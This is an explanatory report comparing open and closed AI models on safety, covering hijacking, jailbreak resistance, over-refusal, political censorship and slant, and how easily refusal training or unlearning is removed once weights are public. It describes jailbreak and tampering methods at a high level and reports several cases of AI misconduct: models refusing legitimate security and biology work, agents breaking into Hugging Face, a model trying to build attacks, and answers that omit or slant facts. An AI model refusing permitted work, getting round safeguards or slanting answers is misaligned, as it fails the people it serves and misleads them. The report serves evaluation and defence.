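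Neither open nor closed models were consistently easier to hijack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, was easier to hijack than either GPT model in the same framework, but Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had the highest hijacking rate of all, in a different framework. With either kind of model, whoever runs an agent can limit the damage by withholding access the agent doesn't need and requiring a person's approval before it sends money or deletes data.

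## Do open models refuse harmful requests less often?

A user can misuse a model by asking it for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. The strongest Chinese open models have refused less often than leading American closed models. But some open models resist misuse as well as the best closed ones, and some closed models resist it poorly. Differences in size, age and developer, along with the filters around closed models, could explain much of the average gap between open and closed models.

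Evaluators measure refusal by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it answers. They can send the requests unchanged to test how the model responds to ordinary users. To test how it responds to users determined to get an answer, they can add a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse.

### What Z.ai's models refuse

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on three kinds of request in July 2026, and the results differed sharply between them. The first set contained 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, with or without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

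The second set contained ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which the model works as an agent to turn a known browser flaw into an attack. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The third set contained sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of these than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so the result measures willingness to help, not how useful the help would be.

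GLM-5.2 therefore seems to refuse requests because of stated bad intentions more than because of the dangerous work itself. That is partly reasonable, because security researchers build attacks on known flaws to show that the flaws are serious, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. But criminals can simply leave out their intentions, so refusing only openly malicious requests offers little protection.

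SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology (research that could help either medicine or an attacker), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. These results are consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests if, as seems likely, SaferAI's tasks weren't openly malicious.

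Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had trained the next version, GLM-5.3, to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A downloaded copy includes the effects of that training but not the screening or monitoring.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks, so the comparison needs outside confirmation. A test using attacks that Anthropic's team had never seen would be fairer to Z.ai.

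Offering a model through the developer's own service doesn't guarantee stronger refusals either. UK AISI and CAISI tested the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot was serving to customers in July, before the weights were public. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks.

### Wording and subject matter

A 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open, to requests in 26 categories of misuse. Around a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The researchers sent each request without follow-up and used no jailbreaks, so a persistent user would probably get more help than these results suggest.

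Here too, models complied more often when the user gave a benign reason for a request (42%) than when the user stated a harmful aim for the same request (17%). They refused about 80% of requests involving explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those on topics such as avoiding detection. Developers may have concentrated on the subjects they expected people to ask about.

In the study, models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. A grader that looked only for a warning would count those answers as refusals and overstate the refusal rate.

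The safest models included both open and closed ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax, from China, close behind. The overall rates don't represent open models well as their developers release them, because the sample included two whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The sample also had only four closed models, too few for a reliable average.

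### Gray Swan's misuse tests

For its tracker, Gray Swan has tested 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, using single messages and longer conversations designed to wear down a refusal. Each model's score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

Among the newest closed models, Gray Swan reports the following rates:

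| Closed model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also pays members of the public, who don't know which model they face, to attack models. In its November 2026 contest, which covered 24 models, attacks succeeded least often against the closed GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 3% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron. In practice the gap could be wider, because a company that hosts a model can ban an account after a few suspicious messages, while someone running an open model privately can keep trying.

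The top and bottom models in a ranking don't show how open and closed models compare overall, and these two also differ in developer and probably in size. Whitehead's headline for the tracker's results doesn't settle the question either, because it was about how models behave as agents, and an agent that cheats on an ordinary task can still refuse to help with a weapon.

### Open models that resist and closed models that don't

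Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute have run more than 5,000 tests on over 120 models. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) left any moderation filters on, since users encounter the models that way. Their score for resistance to jailbreaks is the average of three tests, with 100 the best possible.

| Model | Kind | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 99.5 |
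| Claude 4.5 | Closed | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 90.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3 | Closed | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 51.8 |

Open models rank first and last on this test. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3, so a model can do well on this test without secret weights or enormous size. The one-point difference between Qwen and Claude is too small to matter, but the difference of nearly 30 points between Qwen and Gemini 3 is large enough to matter.

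High scores on these three tests are weaker evidence than high scores on a private test, because the tests draw on published attacks that developers can train against. Alibaba may simply have prepared for them better than Google did. A model can also score well by refusing too much. Deniz and colleagues mention one with a safety score of 99.3 that refuses one in three harmless requests. Even so, the ranking shows that publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model answer harmful requests.

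Closed models also differ widely from one another. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four of them in July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into parts and used software to recombine these at random into 1,000 attacks. Experts chose the parts for another 500. The team called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area.

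| Closed model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert attacks were universal. The cost is what an attacker would spend searching with FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that this isn't a market price, but it does put the four models on one scale.

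The two zeros don't prove that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. With no universal attack found among 1,000 random ones, the true rate could still be as high as about four in 1,000. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Davies said that the UK's AI Security Institute had eventually broken every leading system it tested.

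A newer version of a model isn't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so. FAR.AI says that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. If so, the differences between these closed models would come mostly from how much work each company has put into safeguards.

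Closed models vary widely in how well they resist attacks. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models under attack. GPT-5.2 had a worst-case safety score of 82%, while two other closed models, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 12% and 4%. Davies found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so making a model more capable doesn't by itself make it hard to misuse. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies attributes this increase to engineering work on safeguards.

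Davies also found open models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Given this result and the tests of GLM and Nemotron, the typical open model probably resists misuse less well than the typical closed one. It is harder to tell how much of that difference is due to the weights being public.

### How a sample can create a gap

Comparing averages can mislead if the two groups contain different kinds of model. Suppose large models violate a safety rule 20% of the time and small ones 80% of the time, whether they are open or closed. If a researcher tests 25 closed models, most of them large, and 50 open models, most of them small, the open models will have a higher average violation rate only because more of them are small.

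| | Large models (20% violations) | Small models (80% violations) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 20 | 5 | 32% |
| Open | 10 | 40 | 68% |

Openness has no effect in this example, yet the open models appear more than twice as bad. The closed average is (20 × 20% + 5 × 80%) / 25, or 32%, and the open average is (10 × 20% + 40 × 80%) / 50, or 68%. The whole 36-point gap comes from the mix of sizes. It disappears when models of the same size are compared, because the rates in each column are the same.

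Statisticians call this confounding. Age can distort the comparison in the same way as size if the open group contains older models. The developer can too, if one company with weak safety training contributes many models to a group. Real samples of open models are prone to all three problems. Anyone can download dozens of small and old open models, many of which run on one graphics card, whereas closed developers offer a few recent models and retire the rest.

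The mix of model sizes in a sample can also hide a real difference between open and closed models. If the open models were mostly large and the closed ones mostly small, their average refusal rates could be equal even if every open model refused harmful requests less often than closed models of the same size.

### A hospital robot and 72 models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is unusually well suited to checking for confounding because it records each model's size and release date where known. Nakao and Takemoto had 72 models control a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged the responses, counting as a violation any that broke at least one of the American Medical Association's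 principles of medical ethics.

The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open ones. Individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

Age explains part of this gap. Newer models did better in both groups, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest design among the closed models, had a violation rate of 93.3%, as bad as the worst open models. But age can't explain all of it, because closed models did better than open models released at about the same time, and by a similar margin from January 2024 through April 2026.

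Size matters too, at least among open models. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a statistical model to 45 of them that separates the effects of size and release date. An average open model in this sample had a violation rate of 69%. Being one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) lowered the expected rate by 10.5 percentage points, and being one standard deviation newer lowered it by 13.0. These figures give the following predictions:

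| Open model | Predicted violation rate |
|---|---|
| Average size and release date | 69% |
| One standard deviation larger and newer | 46% |
| Two standard deviations larger and newer | 22% |

The estimate in the last row is slightly below the closed median, so size and age together could account for a gap this wide. The estimate is a rough extrapolation, because it describes a model near or beyond the edge of the sample. Nobody can check this explanation properly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so the researchers could adjust for size only within the open group.

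The choice of developers may widen the gap as well. The closed models all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none came from xAI, whose Grok models did badly in FAR.AI's tests. Llama models made up 17 of the 46 open ones and averaged 80.7%. Without them, the open models in the statistical analysis would average about 62%, still far above the closed median. Fourteen of the open models were medical versions of other open models, and the medical training made no significant difference to safety overall, so the sample partly counts the same underlying models twice.

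Google makes both closed and open models, so a gap between them can't come from one company caring more about safety than another. Its closed Gemini models averaged 28.0% and its open Gemma models averaged 64.4%. Size could still explain some of this gap, because Gemma models are built to be small enough for people to run themselves. Google may also train the two families differently.

The closed models in this study were typically much safer than the open ones. The difference in medians doesn't show that publishing a closed model's weights would make it more likely to harm a patient. The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, so models that normally reason before acting might do better in actual use.

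### Testing a model or testing a system

Filters further complicate the comparison. CAISI tested the American models' refusals with the developers' filters on, but ran the open Chinese models without any filters. It did the same in its hijacking tests.

If a model complies with a share *m* of harmful requests and a filter blocks a share *f* of those answers, the user gets help with

*m* × (1 − *f*)

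of the requests. Suppose that an open model complies 40% of the time and a closed one 60% of the time, and that the closed model's filter catches nine out of ten of its harmful answers. Users of the closed service get help only 6% of the time. The closed service is nearly seven times safer than the bare open model, even though its developer did a worse job of training the model to refuse.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

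| Question | How to run the open model | How to run the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| What help could a malicious person get? | Weights alone | Public service, filters on |
| Which model did its developer train better to refuse? | Weights alone | Same model, filters off |
| Which product should a business offer its customers? | With the filters that the business or its host would use | Public service, filters on |

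The unequal comparison is the right one for the first question, because a malicious person with suitable hardware would run an open model without the filters but can't switch them off in someone else's service. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index around this person. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety filters. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, so that a model can't get the top score by refusing everything.

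Even the bare test can understate the danger from an open model, because users can also train the model to stop refusing. CAISI left the safety training in place and describes its results as a lower bound.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether open developers train their models less carefully, because they can't turn off a closed service's filters. CAISI had versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, but used them to measure ability, not refusal. Running the same harmful requests on those versions would be a simple way to separate the effect of training from that of filters.

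Average refusal rates also matter less to a government worried about a rare but disastrous attack. Timm and colleagues point out that if one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. The risk therefore depends on the weakest safeguard on any model able to help, open or closed. A tiny open model that complies with every request adds little to this risk because it can't help much, but a single capable model that rarely refuses adds a lot. By this standard, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.5 deserve more attention than the average of either group.

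A closed model's score can also go out of date without a new release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, now regularly repeats its test of 542 biology prompts, which range from harmless questions to subjects it thinks models should never discuss. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models from ten developers gave steady results between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. A change that large could reverse a close ranking, so test results for a closed model need a date as well as a model name.

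## When do models withhold or slant answers they should give?

The Anthropic model had been declining most harmless biology prompts before its score jumped in SecureBio's tests. This failure is called over-refusal, and it occurs when a model or the filter around it refuses a legitimate request. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss it. Such a test would also miss political censorship and slant, where a model avoids a subject or repeats a government's version of it. Both problems occur in open and closed models. People who have a model's weights can run it without a host's filters, but they have to train the model further to correct what the developer trained into it.

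### Why stricter filters block more legitimate requests

A typical filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. An engineer studying a piece of malware and a criminal improving it may send nearly the same text, so their requests get similar scores. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more requests from both.

Legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones, so wrongly blocking even a small share of them affects many people. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. A looser filter catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. A stricter filter catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%. For every million requests, the stricter filter would catch 90 more harmful ones and block about 40,000 more legitimate ones.

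| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 990 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Legitimate share of all blocked requests | 92% | 98% |

The stricter filter stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 444 for each additional harmful request stopped. That tradeoff may be worth making to keep someone from building a biological weapon, but not to prevent minor mischief.

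Anthropic blocks some legitimate requests out of caution and calls these requests a "safety margin". With a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

This trade-off comes from moving the threshold of one filter. A filter or model that is better at telling requests apart can make fewer errors of both kinds. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. Four of the models show the range:

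| Open model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did well on both measures, while Airavata, an Indian model, did badly. These are small, older models, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Single words seemed to trigger some refusals. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to reply in case the answer seemed discriminatory.

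### Harmless, borderline and dangerous biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set involves the same kind of work on targets of increasing risk. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human protein, then another that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then a third that binds to a bacterial toxin. Even the third request has a legitimate research purpose, so refusing it isn't clearly right. The benchmark therefore also includes 15 requests with plainly harmful aims, which any well-trained model should refuse.

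The table combines the paper's results for those 15 requests with the other three groups' rates from Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard. Each figure is the share of attempts that the model or its service refused.

| Model | Kind | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3% | 54% | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 4% | 3% | 17% | 96% |
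| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 0% | 1% | 7% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 0% | 0% | 9% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 58% | 52% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 77% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 both refused every plainly harmful request, but Kimi also refused 91% of the harmless ones, while Grok refused only 3%. A ranking by overall refusal rate would put Kimi first, although it barely distinguished harmless requests from harmful ones. Over-refusal also depends on the subject. Kimi K3, a later model from the same company, tried to build software attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

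Most of the Claude refusals probably came from a filter outside the model. On the plainly harmful requests, every Claude refusal came from Anthropic's service blocking the request. When Weidener and colleagues changed the general instructions placed before the questions, the refusal rates of two Claude models moved by at most 7 percentage points, while those of three models from other developers moved by 27 to 87. A separate filter would explain why the Claude rates hardly changed. The results for the other models show that a host's choice of instructions can greatly change how often a model refuses.

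### Defenders locked out

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to use leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log from leaving the company.

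*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 list log analysis and incident response as benign uses that its filters aren't meant to block, so these blocks were errors by Anthropic's own standard.

Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). He was checking the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had helped create. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks and then refused to go further. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a less capable model. Ng's team completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

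Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help developers find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same files with the same request, and the model couldn't tell the attacker from a developer. Hugging Face's case against the filters is stronger, because a victim's log of a past attack is less useful to a new attacker.

Both accounts come from people who promote open models, and neither shows how often closed models refuse defenders' requests. But others have had the same trouble. SC Media quotes a security specialist who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

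David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote of the case that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". But the administration had pushed for strict safeguards a month earlier. In June it blocked the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone got past Fable's cyber safeguards, and it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about that model's safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*). Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

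Closed developers have responded by giving vetted defenders more access. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar programme with reduced safeguards. It also describes a tool that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and gives the customer a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but doesn't let them give the model other instructions. Anthropic later divided its programme into three levels of access, and says that anyone may use its ordinary models to find flaws in their own code.

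Vetting selects a group of users whose requests are less often harmful. If only one in 100,000 requests from approved defenders were harmful, a million requests would include ten harmful ones. The stricter filter in the earlier example also lets ten through, so the developer could switch it off for this group without letting through more harmful requests. Approval isn't much use unless it comes before an attack, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

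### Questions about Chinese politics

China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require the services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines national unity. Regulators check how models answer sensitive questions. In a peer-reviewed 2026 article, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's 2025 model refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Three Chinese models from 2023 refused between 10% and 60% of the time.

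Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China.

The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general weakness in the Chinese models is an unlikely explanation. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

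In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government between versions. Chinese models refused substantially more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed posts that could bring people together more often than they removed criticism.

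The same team's broader comparison was inconclusive. Chinese models seemed more cautious than American ones about harmful political requests in particular, by 18 percentage points, but with only eight models, a gap that large could easily arise by chance. Leaving out two permissive American models reduced the difference to about zero.

Counting refusals also misses censorship in the answers a model does give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused but often left sensitive material out of its final answer after including it in its reasoning. CAISI measures slant by checking how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. NIST reports that in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did.

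How much a model slants its answers can depend heavily on the language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this open model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot, its developer, may have concentrated on Chinese because its regulators and most of its domestic users speak it. An evaluator who tests the model only in English could therefore judge it nearly neutral, even though its answers in Chinese are much more slanted.

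### In the weights or in the service?

A Chinese developer can restrict political answers through training, through filters on its service, or both. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by platforms' content-review systems as refusals, including an inspection error from Qwen's service. As with other safeguards, a downloaded model includes only the restrictions in its weights.

At least some of the censorship is in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and appeared in other models trained on R1's answers. A filter on DeepSeek's service couldn't censor those other models when they ran elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also found the extra caution about China in open models, although their experiment couldn't separate the effects of the weights and the service.

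### Slant in American models

American models are less slanted on CAISI's measure, but they still withhold or slant some answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages and found refusals or omissions in models from every region, mostly on matters sensitive to the developer's home audience.

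Chinese state media can also influence American models through their training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. These figures measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not how much more, so they don't show that Claude is as slanted as DeepSeek.

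The researchers tested whether state media could cause such a shift by training Llama 2, an older open model, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. In nearly 80% of cases, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's. The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on closed models.

Some American models also refuse to criticise authoritarian governments. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, asked ten models for material criticising leaders and governments. It made the requests from Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about freer ones.

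Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and all five about Thailand's king, but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, followed the same pattern. Two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the board's requests, so other American developers could avoid these refusals too. PBS reports that the board could not determine the cause of the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning sometimes cited laws against insulting the monarchy, which don't apply to a user in Australia.

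Anthropic reports a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness. Scores can differ widely between countries and languages even when the average is high, so this result doesn't rule out the slant that these two studies found.

### What can people with the weights correct?

Filters are the easiest fault to correct. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can leave them out, as Hugging Face did, and can also write the instructions that precede each question. Users of a closed model have to apply for vetted access or use a different model.

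Refusals and slant in the weights take more work to remove. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that training on a few thousand examples can shift a model's political answers, and an owner could use the same method to shift them the other way. But the new examples can add their own slant, and they have to include any facts that censorship kept out of the original training data.

Slant is also harder to find than refusal, because a fluent answer gives no sign that something is missing. With an open model that writes out its reasoning, a user can check whether the final answer leaves out facts that appear in the reasoning. Users of any model can ask the same question in two languages, or about two countries, and compare the answers.

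## What happens to safeguards once the weights are public?

Someone who can retrain a model to remove censorship can also remove its protections against misuse. Refusal training is the only one of a closed developer's usual safeguards that is included in a downloaded model, and people who have the weights can often remove it cheaply. Before release, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model more thoroughly or delay publishing the weights. These measures can make misuse harder or give defenders more time, but developers can't recall a model once people have copies. Closed developers keep more control, although resellers and thieves can get around it.

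### What comes with the download

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open model on a host's service | Private copy of an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a jailbreak gets past it | The same, unless the host has altered the model | The owner can remove it |
| Filters | The developer runs them | The host decides | The owner decides |
| Monitoring | The developer can watch for misuse | The host can | Nobody else can |
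| Account bans | The developer can ban a user | The host can, but the user can switch hosts | There is no account to ban |
| Patches | The developer can update the model for everyone | The host decides when to update | The owner can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down | The host can stop offering it | Impossible |

AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans depend on controlling access, so nobody can apply them to every copy of an open model. Refusals can also be weak before anyone alters the weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

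The ability to patch safeguards matters more as time passes. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and can then block a reported method for every user. Z.ai could publish a corrected version of GLM-5.3, but an attacker could keep the old one, and any jailbreak that worked on it would keep working.

Governments also can no longer have a model withdrawn. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, just after a US export restriction had effectively banned Claude Fable 5 (Lambert 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). A similar restriction could not have withdrawn private copies of GLM-5.2.

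### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge that remains in its weights. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has much less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

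1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of keywords. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter discarded those above a threshold.

A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the keywords flagged. This took less computing power but threw away more useful text. In the last phase of training, the second stage cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, many of which would have been ordinary science. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

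The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on questions about the dangerous subjects and did as well on unrelated tests. They were also substantially resistant to learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 further steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Protections added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training.

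That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, so a well-funded group could train on much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Combining filtering with another defence helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that used both extra training and supplied documents.

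It is uncertain how well the result carries over to the largest models. The main test used multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Even the unfiltered model got only about half of these right, compared with a quarter for guessing. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it has learned.

According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), filtering training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It is also hard to find every harmful document in an enormous dataset.

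Cybersecurity ability has caused the most concern about recent open models, but filtering training data is less practical there than in biology, because the knowledge needed to fix software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to attack it. Removing the knowledge of attacks would also damage the coding ability that customers pay for. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws.

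### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model forget dangerous material, a method called unlearning. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal calculations. Both take much less computing power than repeating pretraining with filtered data.

Neither has lasted long against an attacker with the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. This is probably because training after pretraining mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares the effect of such training to a thin wrapper around unchanged abilities.

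These methods still help when a developer combines them with filtering. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking made models less able to use dangerous information in a prompt, which partly made up for filtering's main weakness. But any claim that a model resists tampering covers only the attacks its testers tried. Someone with a private copy can try as many others as they like, and the developer won't see whether any succeed.

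### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can alter the model as an attacker might and measure the result. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models, which it published in August 2025. It trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The altered models still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had placed below its threshold for high risk, and they added little to what other open models could already do.

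Testing a model with its refusals removed gives a better estimate of the danger than testing it with them intact. But the test only informs the decision to publish and doesn't make the weights safer. Attackers may later find better training methods or give the model better tools. The estimate also depends on how hard the developer tries to draw out harmful capabilities, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to try less.

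Comparing a new model with those already public can also let danger build up over successive releases. Suppose a company approves any model that is no more than 10% more dangerous than the best one already public. After ten such releases, the latest model could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the best one public at the start, even though every release passed the test. A fixed limit on what an altered model can do would prevent this increase.

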